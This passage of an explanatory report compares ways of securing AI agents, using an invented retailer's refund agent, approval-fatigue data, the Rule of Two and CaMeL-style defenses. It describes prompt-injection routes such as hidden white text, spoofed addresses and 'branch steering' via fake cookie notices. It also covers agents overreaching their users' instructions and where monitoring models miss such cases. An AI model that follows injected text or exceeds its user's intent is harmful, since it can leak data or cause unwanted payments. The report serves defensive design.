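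The proposal works better for OpenAI's invoice agent, because paying an invoice and renewing a contract are different kinds of action that a rule can separate. Deleting a duplicate is the same action as deleting a genuine complaint, so telling them apart depends on what the messages mean.

Checks on single tasks can also miss harm that tasks cause in combination. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, warned NIST that agents can cause harm together even when each follows its rules, and that monitoring them individually cannot detect this. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that gives unhappy customers goodwill credits. If the refund agent pays Ben $150 for his lamp and the goodwill agent credits him another $150, the retailer has paid twice even though both agents completed their tasks correctly.

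Nguyen and Husain ran into a related problem in their simulation. One request read private data from two offices to build a profile of a person, but it looked exactly like honest work across offices. They flagged such requests for later review because any rule that blocked them would also have blocked the honest work.

### How to write the task down

The protection that task-scoped authority offers depends on which actions the task covers. The agent can do harm with any covered action that the person who gave the task wouldn't want, and it has to leave undone any action the person would want that isn't covered. To avoid both problems, the covered actions would have to match the wanted ones exactly. But what the person wants depends on what they would say about situations that haven't come up yet, and a token can list only things like amounts, records and types of action. This difficulty is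 behind Booth and colleagues' open question about least privilege.

Someone or something also has to write T. The refund agent handles 200 e-mails a day, so no employee will write a separate description for each one. The retailer could use one template for all complaints, but the template would have to be broad enough to cover the unusual ones. It could instead have a model write the description from the instruction, but any misreading would then end up in the token. A model that misread the instruction in Anthropic's e-mail example would authorize the deletion of both sets of messages, and the deletion would pass every later check. A different model might read the instruction correctly, but asking the employee would be more reliable.

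The joint guidance has the same difficulty. The agencies say that agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly because they accomplish "underspecified objectives", but later tell operators to specify "clear, constrained objectives" with explicit prohibitions. The retailer's agent is useful because customers rarely send the same complaint twice in the same words. If the employee could define a duplicate exactly, say as two messages with identical text about the same order, an ordinary program could delete the duplicates and the retailer wouldn't need an agent.

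The advice can still work if the operator limits the agent's results instead of its steps. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it can't deploy the change. Nobody has to predict how the agent will fix the bug, because a bad fix remains a proposal until someone accepts it. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst result an agent can cause before another independent decision.

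Keeping deleted entries for a month works similarly for the duplicates. T would still contain actions that nobody wanted, but the retailer could reverse them. If a complaint disappeared for three weeks, the customer would spend that time with a broken lamp, so the retailer would need to check the deleted entries sooner. This method can't help once an address has been e-mailed out.

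## What each model costs in usefulness

Most protections are more of a burden than storing deleted complaints for a month, and people often switch off the ones that get in the way of their work. There are four burdens to compare: the agent may be unable to do some tasks, employees may have to spend time approving or checking its work, customers may have to wait longer, and somebody has to write and update the permissions.

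The table roughly rates each trust model's effect on usefulness. The ratings are judgments based on how the designs work, because researchers have measured only parts of that effect.

| Trust model | Tasks lost | Human time | Delay | Work on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat program | Few, since the agent keeps broad access | High, for approvals and reading samples | Long when an action waits for a person | Low, since one role covers many tasks |
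| Zero trust | Few, unless a policy blocks honest but unusual requests | Low | Usually tiny, but minutes if AI agents decide | High, with a policy for each resource |
| Outside client | Many, since the API must offer every operation | Moderate, for work the agent hands over | Short, except for that work | High at first, to build the operations |
| Separate category with task-scoped authority | Anything outside the task's description | Moderate, for decisions about new commitments | Short | High, with a description for each type of task |

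Setting an agent's permissions takes more work than it may seem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. The developer of an Android app knows what the app does and can pick its permissions from a fixed set. No developer can do this for an agent, because the user describes the task in ordinary language and may change it partway through. A rule against sharing sensitive data also has to cover every route the agent could use, including shell commands and web addresses.

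Permissions that expire after each task create extra work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they work poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

A company can avoid much of this work by having a person approve each action. The agent keeps all its abilities, and nobody has to predict what it will need. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code worked this way by default, asking users before it ran commands or changed files. But people who see many requests stop paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop.

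Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

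That is plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. It would not work as well for the refund agent, because the reply may already have gone out by the time an employee interrupts the agent.

Later figures suggest that many users barely check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of individual requests. About 62 percent had at some point turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

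Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

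The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer would. Some of the decline may also be because people who click through quickly could reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that a company shouldn't count on approvals without testing its own reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requests people passively click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

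Human oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and that model had no access to any checks made outside the conversation.

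### Asking less often

The same research found that only 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those, it would make about eight requests per 1,000 calls, few enough that a person might read them. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer. The refund agent e-mails customers all day, so it would still have to ask for approval before every reply.

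Another remedy is to have the user approve a whole plan, which Fisher and Galluzzo call a "flight plan", before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They evidently read the plans, but many may reject one because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. In its reply to CAISI, Anthropic added that plans have to be short enough to read, which gets harder as agents take on longer jobs. A plan also offers little protection against manipulation unless something makes the agent stick to the plan after reading a stranger's text.

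An agent can also ask questions unprompted. Anthropic told CAISI that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. The refund agent should have asked about the second lamp complaint instead of overreaching. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

A sandbox can replace many approvals, because nobody needs to approve each step if the agent can't reach anything important from inside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxing works best when the results can stay inside until someone accepts them, as a proposed code change can. The refund agent could draft replies in a sandbox, but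 every reply and refund would eventually have to leave it, and the retailer would then face the same choice about whether to require approval.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

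In an earlier evaluation, the reviewing model wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without saying that the agent could overwrite the project's history. The reviewing model misread the instruction much as an overreaching agent does.

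Automatic review saves a lot of human time, but Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. Having a second model review requests would probably be safer for the retailer if its employees now approve every request without checking it, but it might be worse if they read each one carefully.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can also avoid approvals by giving the agent fewer abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to steal private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack.

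The combination is easy to create by accident. Willison describes a tool for connecting agents to GitHub that could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes. Connecting this one tool gave the agent all three abilities.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

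- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's. It includes changes such as payments and deletions, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

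The refund agent has all three. The table shows what it could still do if the retailer removed one.

| What the retailer removes | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Handle messages from approved senders | Read complaints from the public |
| Sensitive access | Explain the returns policy to anyone | Look up an order or pay a refund |
| Changes and outside communication | Draft replies and recommend refunds | Send a reply or pay a refund |

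Each version leaves out much of the job the retailer wanted done. The rule also excludes an assistant that answers strangers' emails using its owner's files, an accounts agent that pays invoices from new suppliers overnight, and a programming agent that reads public bug reports and repairs private code unattended. Meta acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for background work, because asking a person is disruptive or ineffective there.

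Agents doing other jobs lose little usefulness. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the web without access to private accounts. Another is a travel assistant that can see its user's details but needs confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. Most people would probably want to confirm a booking anyway.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change can't complete the chain. An agent could read competitors' prices on the web and then compare them with the retailer's sales figures once all outside communication is turned off. An injection on a competitor's page could distort the comparison but couldn't send the figures anywhere.

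The Rule of Two does little about the other two failures. Meta says it isn't sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trusted employees' instructions satisfies the rule and can still delete genuine complaints. The rule is also blunt, because it counts the agent's abilities without considering how data moves between them. An agent that can send a customer's address only to that customer has all three abilities but is much less dangerous than one that can send it to anyone.

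### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, follows the movement of data. It lets an agent have all three properties but prevents untrusted text from deciding what the agent does. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's e-mail address in a team's chat channel and tell Bob about a meeting at 3 p.m. CaMeL handles the task like this:

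1. A planning model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. The planning model never sees what is in the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs Bob's address, a separate quarantined model reads the chat messages. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an e-mail address.
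4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a chat message telling the agent to forward everything in the channel. The quarantined model might try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding anything. The attacker also can't add a step to the program, because the program already exists.

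The attacker can still influence the values. A message claiming that Bob has a new address could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the meeting note would go there. A policy that refuses recipients from untrusted sources would stop this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to confirm the address, or the company would have to supply it from a trusted directory.

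For the refund agent, the planning model could write one program for all complaints. The program would look up the sender's order, have the quarantined model extract the reason for the complaint, and reply to the address on the account. A hidden request for other customers' addresses would fail because no step looks them up. Hidden text could still change the extracted reason, so the unjustified refund remains possible.

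The program also needs a branch for every type of request. A customer might e-mail to ask for one lamp to be replaced, the other refunded and both parcels collected from a neighbor. An ordinary agent could work out the steps from the e-mail, but CaMeL doesn't let the e-mail add steps, so an employee would have to take over.

### How much work CaMeL gives up

Researchers usually measure this loss on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted injections. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL and similar defenses reduce the share of tasks an agent completes by up to 30 percent compared with an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Both can be right, because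 30 percent is the largest reduction reported.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think the usual comparison is unfair to the defenses. A protected agent has to finish without any help, since a blocked action counts as a failure. The unprotected agent takes every action freely, although a careful company would make it ask first. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task:

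TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

Task completion rate (TCR) is measured for a given k, the number of approvals allowed. At k = 0 the agent works alone, and with unlimited approvals only its ability limits how many tasks it completes. By this measure, a basic system that tracks data can cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because it asks for approval only when it can't establish that an action is safe.

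Whether the defense saves time depends on what the company would do without it. It saves time for a company that checks every important action. Many Claude Code users had already turned approvals off, so for people like them it would add interruptions and block some tasks.

Newer systems recover some of the lost work. FIDES, a Microsoft system, hides untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but lets the model open the text if needed. Opening it restricts what the agent may do afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES. It shows the planning model which actions the policy restricts, so the model can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and at best needed about half as many approvals.

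Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the person has to notice anything wrong with the e-mail, and the retailer's attacker wrote in white text on a white background. An employee who endorsed that e-mail would give the hidden line the same authority as the rest, so the retailer would need to display the text exactly as the model receives it. The tests did not measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in harmless runs and assumed that the person would say yes.

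CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so an agent might analyze a security alert at length and then fail at the last step because nobody had approved disconnecting the affected computer. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, reduces this wasted time by checking the whole program before it starts. If it finds a violation, it describes the problem to the planning model, which tries to repair the program, perhaps by adding the missing approval. CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs because it treats loops in a simplified way.

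The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally checks the screen after each click, but CaMeL's planning model has no access to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model plan in advance for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice appearing. A quarantined model then checks the screen to identify which situation applies. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

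It also allowed an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Because its plan includes clicking on cookie notices, the agent clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

### A worked example with invented figures

To compare how useful the refund agent is under each model, suppose that it handles 500 e-mails a day and that 150 of them lead to refunds, 30 of which are for more than $100. An employee takes one minute to check a case. The payment service accepts at most one refund per e-mail, up to the usual $200. The retailer and all these figures are invented.

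The largest possible loss is what the retailer would lose if the agent went wrong on every e-mail and nobody noticed until the end of the day. With no checks, that is 500 × $200, or $100,000, and the agent could also send out the whole customer list.

If an employee checks every case, the work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Checking only refunds above $100 takes 30 minutes, but the agent could still refund $100 on each of the 500 e-mails, for a total of $50,000. It could also leak the customer list, because nobody reads its replies.

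The retailer could instead confine the agent to one customer at a time. This borrows from the on-behalf-of design, but the agent can still approve refunds. In each run, it can open only the sender's records and reply only to the address on the account. It can then no longer handle some cases, such as a gift that one customer bought and another is returning. If 5 percent of e-mails are like this and each takes an employee six minutes, they add 150 minutes of work a day.

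| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Largest refund loss in a day | Other customers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | $100,000 | Exposed |
| Check every case | 8 hours 20 minutes | Nothing, if the employee misses nothing | Safe, on the same condition |
| Check refunds above $100 | 30 minutes | $50,000 | Exposed |
| One customer at a time | 2 hours 30 minutes | $100,000 | Safe |
| One customer at a time, and check refunds above $100 | 3 hours | $50,000 | Safe |

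Checking every case looks best only if the employee stays alert. At one case a minute, the employee would reach the fiftieth case in under an hour, and by that point Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5 percent of dangerous commands. An employee would surely notice 500 bad refunds in a row, so the more likely danger is a few bad ones among hundreds of good ones. The checks would also take longer than an eight-hour shift, so some customers would wait until the next day.

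Checking only the larger refunds takes half an hour of staff time and halves the possible refund loss. Confining the agent takes five times as much staff time and doesn't reduce the refund loss, but it prevents the leak.

The daily cap on total refunds suggested for the API would do more than either to limit the money at risk. If refunds normally come to $9,000 a day, a $12,000 cap would reduce the largest loss in every row to at most $12,000 without routine checks, although it could delay honest refunds on a busy day. Checking the larger refunds would then no longer lower the worst case, but it could still catch individual frauds.

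The result depends on how many complaints involve more than one customer. If 15 percent did, confinement would take 7 hours and 30 minutes of staff time, almost as much as checking everything. A retailer that sells mostly gifts might therefore choose differently from one that sells mostly lamps. The table also leaves out complaints that the agent deletes or closes unread. None of these arrangements reliably prevents that unless an employee reviews those actions too.

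### Short tests and vendors' own figures

The published measurements probably understate what strict rules cost in long jobs. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison, an AgentDojo plan contained about five tool calls on average, whereas their plans for operating a computer contained about 41. Every call is another chance for a policy to block legitimate work. If a policy wrongly blocked 1 percent of calls, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 5 percent of tasks with five calls and 34 percent of tasks with 41. (The 1 percent is invented, and an agent would not make every call in its plan.)

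Most studies also test one defense at a time. To compare the trust models fairly, a company would need to run the same agent on the same month of e-mails under each one and record tasks completed, staff time, delays and harm. The experiments with CaMeL and Prudentia come closest, but they compare ways of controlling data inside an agent. They don't include the cost of investigating a suspicious agent, building an API or maintaining a zero-trust policy for years.

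Much of the evidence about savings comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests than others. Those users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, but this doesn't show how long an employee would have taken or how long the review took.

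Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's research on autonomy. Programmers keep old versions of their work and usually review changes before releasing them, so they can let an agent run for hours. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not apply to other kinds of work.
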